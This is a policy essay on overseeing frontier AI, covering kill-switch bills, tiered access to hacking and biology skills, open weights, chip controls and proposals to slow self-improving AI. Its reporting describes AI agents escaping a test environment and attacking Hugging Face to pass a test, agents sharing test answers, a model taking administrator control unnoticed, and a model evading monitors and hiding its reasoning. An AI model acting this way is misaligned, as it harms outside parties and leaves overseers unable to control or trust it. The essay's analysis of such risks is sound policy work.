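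A company that accepted this limit could fall behind rivals that didn't, and would be tempted to choose easier auditors or move work into projects hidden from them. Bodkin and colleagues reply that a large hidden project would be hard to run because it needs so much computing power, and that requirements on all competing companies would be the best protection against gradual weakening of the limit. They also acknowledge that some companies and researchers openly want AI research without human inspection.

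No company has tried comprehension audits yet. The proposed first step is a pilot in which failing an audit would not stop anything. This is sensible because two auditors might disagree about how much understanding is enough. The pilot would also show whether auditors can tell real understanding from well-rehearsed answers.

### A named supervisor

Financial regulation offers a simpler way to keep a person responsible. Broker-dealers, the firms that trade shares and other securities, must name the people who supervise their staff and automated systems. If a trading algorithm malfunctions, the firm can't escape liability by blaming the software.

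The National Law Review would apply the same idea to AI. A company using a highly autonomous system would assign it to a senior person with the authority to pause it and enough understanding to know when to do so. Written procedures would describe how the company monitors the system and when a person must review what it has done. A model that can change its own code would need much more supervision than one that drafts emails.

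Regulators would not need to understand every technical detail to require that a named person approve certain decisions, and that person would have good reason to ask awkward questions first. But people usually discover a faulty trading algorithm because it loses money, whereas a subtle error in training code may go unnoticed until the next model is finished, or even after that.

The supervisor could also become a scapegoat. At a company with tens of thousands of agents, such as Anthropic, someone nominally responsible for thousands of them might take the blame for work no individual could have followed. A company could reduce this risk by giving each supervisor a limited area and using comprehension audits to check that they understand it.

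### Two bills that would let the government order a stop

Rep. Ted Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, whose section 8 contains its own emergency powers, reached the House the same day. Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first, but they are the most detailed drafts available to the next Congress.

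| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of commerce, after consulting the under secretary for AI security |
| Companies covered | Those that offer AI systems costing over $100 million in computing to develop, and earn at least $500 million a year from them | Any that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model |
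| Required finding | A "covered incident" has occurred | Development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable |
| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition filed within 60 days | Final orders only, in the federal district court in Washington; constitutional claims at any time |
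| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, which would be useful even if the government never issued an order. Incidents that could trigger an order would include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealing an action or ability from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Only the fourth trigger, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million, requires damage. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the government's power more narrowly, as one for cases where a deployed model causes catastrophic harm.

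The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the system. The company would preserve the model's weights and logs, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Government inspectors would then verify this. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused.

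The bill is mainly about AI services. Its list of possible actions includes stopping a model from running but doesn't mention training. It is also unclear whether the bill would apply to a model the company had never offered to outsiders.

Under the FRONTIER Act text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the secretary of commerce would start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing. The secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. To extend the restrictions, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons, and each renewal would need a new finding.

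An order could apply to part of what a company does. For instance, the secretary could forbid a developer to use a model to train its successor but let customers keep using it. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by copying the model's abilities into a new one. Because the emergency powers have no minimum revenue requirement, they would apply even to a laboratory that sold nothing and used its AI only for research.

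### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills escaped the environment meant to contain them and coordinated on a makeshift message board. METR's August report found that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to the National Law Review, their goal was only to pass a test they believed they would otherwise fail, and none of them alerted a researcher.

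OpenAI's report dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 20 July, a week after it ended, the company worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

An emergency order would have come too late to prevent the attack. An official who heard about it from Hugging Face on 16 July would still have needed to know which developer and model to name, because the FRONTIER Act requires an order to identify both.

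Once OpenAI had identified its agents, the AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could have argued that an attack on an outside company is no longer part of a controlled test, though OpenAI could have replied that the agents were in a test throughout. The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public, so the drafters probably didn't have this case in mind. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

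The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers have no such exclusion, but to use them the secretary would have needed to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so the case for using the powers would have depended on what the same agents could do next. OpenAI had also begun to contain the agents without an order.

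The government might have used its time better by finding out what had happened. A commentator quoted in Platformer pointed out that, on the public evidence, the agents could have left copies of themselves running inside OpenAI or even copied their own weights out of the company, though he doubted that they had. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government demand testimony and documents, and an order would require the company to preserve its logs. Those powers could have helped settle the question if the testing exclusion didn't prevent their use.

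Reserved decisions wouldn't have stopped the attack either. A person could decide whether to start the test, but the agents didn't ask anyone before leaving it. A named supervisor would have had a personal reason to find out how well the test was isolated. A comprehension audit might have revealed that staff didn't understand the test's weak points, if the auditors had happened to choose it.

Detection would have made more difference than any of these powers, and outsiders have done much of it. Reuters reported in September that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to exchange answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who then kept finding new sites where agents had gathered.

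The reporting deadlines in the bills don't solve this problem. A company would have 15 days to report an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act and 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act, but it can't report something it hasn't noticed. Congress could also require every frontier developer to search its records when a victim reports an attack that looks like the work of AI agents, and to report within a day whether it found matching activity. With good enough records, OpenAI might have identified its agents by 17 July. That three-day difference would matter a lot if the agents were still active.

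### Mistaken and abusive orders

A government could also use its power to stop dangerous projects against safe ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company ordered to stop could lose 45 days before a court considered whether the order was justified, unless the company had a constitutional claim. Anthropic chose a delay of about that length for its own training run in November. Losing that much time would be expensive for a large developer but would probably not put it out of business, while a smaller one in the middle of raising money might not survive.

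The secretary of commerce would have the final say and could ignore the under secretary's advice. A president who wanted to punish a company, or help its rival, might press the secretary to issue an order. The bill has some protection against this. The secretary could not issue another provisional order on essentially the same facts, and would have to send each order to Congress within three days. A court could later overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, though judges applying that standard usually defer to the government on technical questions.

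The FRONTIER Act would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders with no hearing or time limit. But an official who wanted to avoid the procedure could give a different reason, and a court would have to decide whether that reason was the real one.

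The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies earlier access to a court but sets no expiry date for orders. It also defines an incident so broadly that an AI system pursuing any goal its developer didn't intend could qualify, even if it causes little or no harm. Read literally, the definition might include a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work. The proportionality requirement would make a full shutdown hard to defend in such a case, but the secretary would still have a lot of discretion.

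Congress could combine the better parts of the two bills. An order could expire after 45 days, as in the FRONTIER Act, and a judge would review the evidence in the first week while the restrictions stayed in place. The government could still act the same day, and a company with a strong case wouldn't have to wait six weeks to make it.

A shutdown can also harm people who rely on the system. If a hospital used a model to schedule operations, switching it off without warning could be more dangerous than leaving it on for another hour. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the government consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. The rules could require milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version. Companies would have to prepare those alternatives in advance, because few could build them during an emergency.

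### Rogue agents or careless companies

Many reports, including DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), called the AI systems "rogue". Some critics think the word hides ordinary negligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies, told PBS that cyber-security firms saw OpenAI's security failures as "amateur hour". Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* describes the July attack more plainly, as a system trying to ace a test by breaking into the server that held the answers.

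If this is right, a company that gives hacking agents a way onto the internet needs better security and should pay for the damage, and it makes little sense to talk as if the agents had rebelled. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that several developers have seen similar behaviour despite "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it, which suggests that poor security is not the full explanation.

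Both explanations are probably partly true. Better isolation might have contained the agents regardless of what caused their behaviour. But isolation has to keep improving as models get better at hacking, and one company fixing its network is unlikely to solve a problem that appears at several. Negligence is also a poor argument against emergency powers, because a careless company is the least likely to stop on its own.

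The critics are right that the law should let regulators respond without first settling what an AI system was "trying" to do. The National Law Review suggests that regulators define prohibited conduct, such as an AI system escaping its permitted environment or accessing other systems without authorisation. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly have met that description.

### Copies that nobody can switch off

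A shutdown order only works if someone controls the system. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can download the model, modify it and run it independently. Rep. Ted Lieu said in comments published by his office that the AI Kill Switch Act as written would not affect such models, and he called them a difficult problem.

The FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would not normally bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model or stolen it.

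Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, but tests on Wednesday show that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. A provisional order on Thursday could keep the weights inside the company. By Saturday there might be thousands of copies, and an order to the developer would shut down only the copies it runs itself. For models like this, the power to restrict development and internal use is much more useful than the power to shut down a public service.

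## Limiting who can use the most dangerous skills

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide who uses the model and for what. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the public a version of their best model that refuses the riskiest hacking requests, and let vetted customers use a version that refuses fewer. Anthropic does the same for biology.

It is hard to decide which help to restrict because attackers and defenders want much of the same help. Suppose a hospital's appointment software leaves room for names of up to 64 characters but never checks their length, and an AI agent notices that a longer name overwrites other parts of the computer's memory. The software's maker can fix this flaw with a line or two of code, but a criminal can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the computer. The maker may also want a working exploit to prove that the flaw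 is real.

Growing a virus can be a step towards a vaccine or a weapon. A chemist has to learn what makes a compound toxic to keep a medicine safe, and the same knowledge could help someone make a poison. Since legitimate and malicious requests may look identical, developers consider who is asking as well as what they ask for.

### How the tiers work

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a small group of testers would get access to Astra's advanced hacking skills first. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI would not name the organisations. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber-security defenders, and paying customers were to follow within days. The public version can review code for security flaws but refuses to write exploits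 that demonstrate them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, while Claude Mythos is for vetted organisations and some vetted individuals. Anthropic has let Fable look for software flaws since version 5.1, but Fable blocks most biology research and requests to exploit software flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cyber-security and Opus 5 for biology).

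The table shows the arrangements for hacking skills in late November 2026. Biologists apply to Anthropic through a separate programme.

| Level | OpenAI's Astra | Anthropic's Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Reviews code; refuses to write exploits | Fable finds flaws; blocks exploits and penetration testing (trial break-ins) |
| Basic vetting | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations; on its own, leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations; malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
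| Stricter vetting | Daybreak Red, for organisations; fewer refusals | Red Team Access, for organisations; penetration testing and exploit development by up to 75 people |
| Strictest vetting | GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for some Daybreak Red organisations | Specialized Access, for up to 25 people per organisation; testing systems such as power grids |

OpenAI said in September that access to Astra's advanced skills through Daybreak Blue would follow the first tests. As of late November, it was still reducing Astra's refusals only for organisations with the stricter Red approval. Google similarly limits its Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber model to vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

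Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the vetting in detail. If the hospital had its own penetration testers and wanted Red Team Access, it would go through these steps:

1. An administrator gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, and describes the team's work.
2. The hospital provides evidence of its security programme and its testers' skills, such as professional certificates. It also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
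3. It declares that it uses background checks, devices under its own control and logins that resist phishing.
4. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower. If the hospital qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits.
5. The administrator gives access to the approved staff. Anthropic normally keeps records of what they do, so that it can look for misuse, and can withdraw access at any time.

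For Specialized Access, the US government helps Anthropic review every organisation.

Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this vetting to the identity checks that banks must make before opening an account. The comparison also suggests a weakness, since some bank customers launder money despite these checks, and an approved security firm could likewise employ a criminal or have a password stolen by one. The vetting also relies partly on the applicant's own word.

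The tiers change what people can get from the models. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported a test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2 per cent, and a specialised model for Daybreak Red customers completed 95 per cent.

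But a determined attacker might get past the public safeguards without applying to anyone. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The real risk should be lower, because OpenAI also screens requests with separate software and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

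### How much the models help an attacker

The case for restrictions is strongest in cybersecurity. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. A model that can do this can link many stages of an attack without a person guiding each one. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

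More recent models have succeeded against real software. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to run commands on the computer when a file was opened. OpenAI reported this about its own product, but had little reason to exaggerate a result that delayed the product's release. An attacker would still need to get someone to open the file and to avoid being noticed afterwards.

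Evidence in biology is much weaker. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether AI helped 153 novices do laboratory work. Those with AI help did not do significantly better on the main outcome than those without it. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot from that period could quickly turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

The trial is weak evidence that current models are harmless. It used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has tested those of 2026. It was also too small to rule out that the models gave useful help. If 10 per cent of people succeeded without AI and 20 per cent with it, a trial with 153 people in two equal groups would fail to detect the difference more than half the time. We can also learn little from it about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from better designs.

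Current models are good at some of that design work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 85.1 per cent on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target. This skill is valuable for making medicines, and a high score doesn't mean the model can help someone build a weapon. Restricting access to biology skills is therefore mainly a precaution, which is easier to justify where an error could cause an epidemic than where the worst outcome is a failed experiment.

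### What the restrictions cost legitimate researchers

Many cyber-security workers have had frontier models refuse a lot of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This is hard to avoid, because legitimate users probably far outnumber criminals. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that blocks 99 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of legitimate ones will block 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones in every million.

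Better filters can block fewer legitimate requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cyber-security requests than Fable 5.1 and about 40 per cent fewer biology requests. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the old cyber-security blocks were unnecessary, but outsiders would need to test the filters to confirm this.

Vetting favors large organizations over small firms and independent researchers. A large bank can easily produce certificates and assign someone to complete the application. An independent researcher can get only Anthropic's lowest tier, which doesn't include exploit development, even if she is better at it than the bank's staff. A small firm can get Red Team Access, but if it lacks the standard industry credentials, it needs at least two certified testers and a business registration that is a year old. A firm that tests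 its customers' systems needs separate approval for that work.

Anthropic also considers which country an organisation operates in and whether that country's government might force it to share its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible, but acting on them gives a private company a lot of influence over which hospitals and power companies get the best defences. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but has no independent body to appeal to. Governments could create one without taking over every decision, and could require developers to publish how many applications they reject and why.

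### Models that anyone can download

Vetting works only while the developer controls the model. Nobody vets the users of an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap held for hacking, a skill that OpenAI restricted in September would be available to everyone the following January. But the estimate is for general ability, so particular skills could spread faster or more slowly.

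Restricting a model sometimes doesn't delay misuse, because other models already have the same skills. After an outside report that Fable 5 had found several software flaws and written an exploit for one, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted to put Fable 5 back on sale. Still, the finding shows that a government should check what existing models can do before it restricts a new one.

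Restricting Mythos seems to keep some skills out of reach. A security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found were missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. At least one rival model found each of the remaining flaws, so restricting Mythos alone would do little to keep people from finding them.

In late 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the House proposed limiting open-weight models by banning Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. Their investigation found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, widely use Chinese models, but it did not establish that this had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

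Such a ban could protect the government from hidden flaws in the models it uses. It would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals could still download Chinese models and use them to attack hospitals. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would address misuse more directly, but it would have to cover developers in several countries, and it would take free tools away from the researchers who can't get through the vetting.

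### What defenders can do in four months

Four months can be very useful if defenders spend the time repairing software. OpenAI argues that defenders should get the best models before attackers can use similar ones at scale. For example, its researchers used the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber model to find a serious flaw in Chrome, which Google then fixed. Once people install the fix, attackers can't use that flaw against them, even with an open-weight model that can find it.

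But finding flaws is now much faster than repairing them. OpenAI says the same model found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel of a popular operating system, the core program that controls a computer. Repairing them would take the maintainers about 16 weeks at 25 fixes a week, nearly the whole four months, and about 40 weeks at ten a week.

Users then have to install the repairs. Anthropic found that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows kernel flaw that had already been disclosed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A published fix can therefore put people who install it late in more danger, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. If the hospital in the earlier example updates its computers once a month, it could be exposed for weeks.

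Money for fixing security flaws may matter as much as restricting access, particularly for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promises $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects. According to ITPro, more than 30 projects, including the Python programming language, have joined Patch the Planet, an initiative OpenAI helped start.

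There is some evidence that repeated repairs work. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws. But Mythos 5.2 still did roughly twice as well as the previous version at finding them. Firefox is getting safer against older models, but its engineers have more flaws to fix with each new model.

A four-month restriction would help defenders much less in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before anyone benefits. Restrictions on biology would have to last much longer to give defenders the same advantage, and open-weight models make long restrictions difficult.

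### Stolen and copied models

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its skills without any vetting, so tiered access depends on protecting the weights. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, but it doesn't stop an intruder who controls a machine already running the model.

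The intruder could even be the model itself. During testing, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff did not notice immediately, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Nothing suggests that it copied its weights, but a developer that protects weights only against outsiders may leave them within reach of its own agents.

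A rival can also copy some abilities without stealing anything, through a technique called distillation, which means training its model on another model's answers. Three American security agencies warned in September that AI companies based in China were doing this on a large scale. The House investigation describes developers using fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the answers. Identity checks make this harder, and a public model that refuses to write exploits gives a rival fewer of them to learn from. But the rival can still copy general coding ability and then add hacking skills with its own training.

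### Controls on chips

Export controls on AI chips could lengthen the four months. Chinese companies develop many of the leading open-weight models, and with fewer advanced chips they would need more time to match the best American ones. But the controls wouldn't remove models already published, and a criminal needs far fewer chips to run a model than a company needs to train it.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip export policy. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

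Chinese developers had been using restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power at data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to deal with this. A week later it put trading restrictions on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

Members of Congress from both parties want to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act, one of several proposals, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, but Congress had not settled the final text by 1 December.

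Better algorithms weaken chip controls, as they do computing thresholds, because a Chinese developer that halves the computing it needs can manage with half the chips. A ban would also give it a stronger reason to buy chips made in China. Governments probably can't hold Chinese developers back permanently, so the controls are most useful if governments use any extra months to repair software.

The US government has also applied export controls to a model. According to Anthropic's product page for Mythos, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and the company later restored it for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. So officials already have some power over who can use a model. But export law mainly concerns transfers to foreign countries and people, so it would be poorly suited to stopping an American company from using its own model in its own laboratory.

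### Use inside the developer

Customer access rules don't limit what a developer does with its own model. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents that carried it out were in an internal test, where those safeguards did not apply. A law requiring every customer to pass Anthropic's vetting would not have prevented the attack.

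OpenAI has since added some protection for internal use. It monitors everything that Astra and similar models do, including their written reasoning, and requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. But Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and it evaded the company's monitors in some tests where it was told to.

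The tiers also don't limit automated AI R&D. They restrict hacking and biology, so customers can still use the public version of Astra or Fable to improve a training algorithm. Governments could treat AI research as a dangerous skill and require vetting for customers who use large numbers of agents for it. But the developers, who would still have the best models, the most chips and the strongest reason to use both, could do this research without anyone's permission.

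## Slowing, capping or banning self-improving AI

Some proposals would limit AI R&D itself, including research that developers do with their own models on their own chips. These proposals range from an agreement to slow down to a permanent ban, and someone can reasonably support one while opposing the others.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing by agreement | The speed of frontier development at the companies or in the countries that join | As long as the members keep to it |
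| A speed limit | How much more capable the best models may become in a given period | Until the government changes the limit |
| A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement | AI systems that develop their successors without real human direction | No fixed end |
| A ban on superintelligence | AI systems that outperform people at most kinds of thinking | Permanently |

### Pacing and speed limits

Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July.

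The signatories argue that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole, and they want the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They do not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The wording probably helped attract signatures, since someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary could still want the option.

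In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up, according to World Journal's *曾喊話產業「放慢腳步」 Anthropic系統開發速度躍去年兩倍*. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on pace, and cooperation between countries. Meanwhile, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, has the longest timetable. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making developers more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a specified level of capability.

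A speed limit of the kind Chan and colleagues suggest would cap how much AI models could improve in a given period. If a government allowed each company's best model to gain 10 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company improving at 19 points a year would reach the limit in a little over six months. For the rest of the year, it could make the model cheaper or safer, but not more capable.

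The company could also keep looking for better algorithms and save them for later. A speed limit on models would do little to stop this, and after a few years the company might have enough unused discoveries to make a very large jump when the limit ended. The company could also train a model to do badly on the tests in the index. A government would therefore need to see the company's research as well as its scores.

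Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a simpler rule in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. The company with the best model would not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. Howard reasons that the frontier would then stop advancing, and the leader could not use its model to increase its power over everyone else. His claim about power is more convincing than his claim about the frontier, because the second-placed company could use the leader's model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to that company. Howard himself doesn't want a slowdown and would rather open the technology to more people.

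### The two bans

No frontier developer has reported research at AL5, the level of full autonomy. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would therefore require companies to give up little today, which makes this a good time to pass one. Even Dean Ball, who opposes broader bans, supports laws around the world to keep people in actual control of AI development. But a company could comply by having someone approve work they don't understand, so a ban would need something like comprehension audits to have much effect.

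Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

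The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage of development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution.

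The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their first summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition arguably included some models already on sale. The later release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

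The new wording is better but still quite vague. A model might beat the average adult at 80 per cent of mental tasks but the best specialists at only 20 per cent. It would exceed human performance in most domains only if the comparison is with the average adult. A developer could face 20 years in prison without knowing which comparison a court would use.

Casar also said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". This wording suggests a ban on AI replacing researchers rather than helping them, which Ball might accept. But the pause on advanced development would stop much of the work either way.

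How long the pause lasted would depend on the new department. A president who opposed the pause could end it by quickly writing weak rules, while one who supported it could take years to write strong ones. Meanwhile, developers would have a good reason to help finish the rules, as they would under the default rules that Kornbluh proposes.

Sanders and Casar present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Some employees at these companies agree with the sponsors, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

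The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It will lapse in early January, and in the next Congress it would have to survive a filibuster and a possible veto from Trump, who has resisted much milder rules.

### The argument for slowing down

The argument for limiting self-improving AI has four premises:

1. AI systems can take over AI R&D.
2. Better AI speeds up the research by more than diminishing returns slow it down.
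3. Human oversight can't keep up with research at that pace.
4. A slowdown is feasible and doesn't simply hand the lead to a rival.

Not every proposal needs all four. A temporary pause could make sense without any acceleration if progress were already too fast for the people checking it. Supporters of a permanent ban don't need a view on speed, because they think superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it arrived.

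AI systems have already taken over much of the engineering in AI R&D, but it's unclear whether they can take over the rest. CSET ranks the work, from lowest to highest, as engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 it knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues have since tested some of the judgement this work requires, with poor results. Because full automation would have to include strategy and leadership, outsiders might see little evidence of it until shortly before it happened.

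CSET suggests watching how quickly AI systems move from mastering one kind of research work to the next. If they took three years to master engineering and one year to master experiments, for example, a government would have reason to prepare for the next step to come within months.

### When better AI speeds up AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the most explicit account of the feedback in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI systems could do all of AI R&D but the supply of chips stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, which they define to include training methods, data and the tools around a model.

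Better software gives a company more and better AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. The balance between these two effects depends on *r*, the number of times software capability doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month is proportional to its capability. Each time capability doubles, the research required for the next doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), while the research done each month doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the last.

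If the first doubling takes four months, the length of later ones depends on *r*. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but twice as much research gets done each month. Each doubling therefore takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the second takes about 3.6 months. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so the second takes about 5.4 months.

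| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.4 months | 4 months | 58 months |
| All ten doublings | 25 months | 40 months | 214 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as capable. In this model, they take about two years if *r* is 1.2 and almost 18 years if it is 0.7, so a fairly small disagreement about *r* leads to very different views on whether a slowdown is needed.

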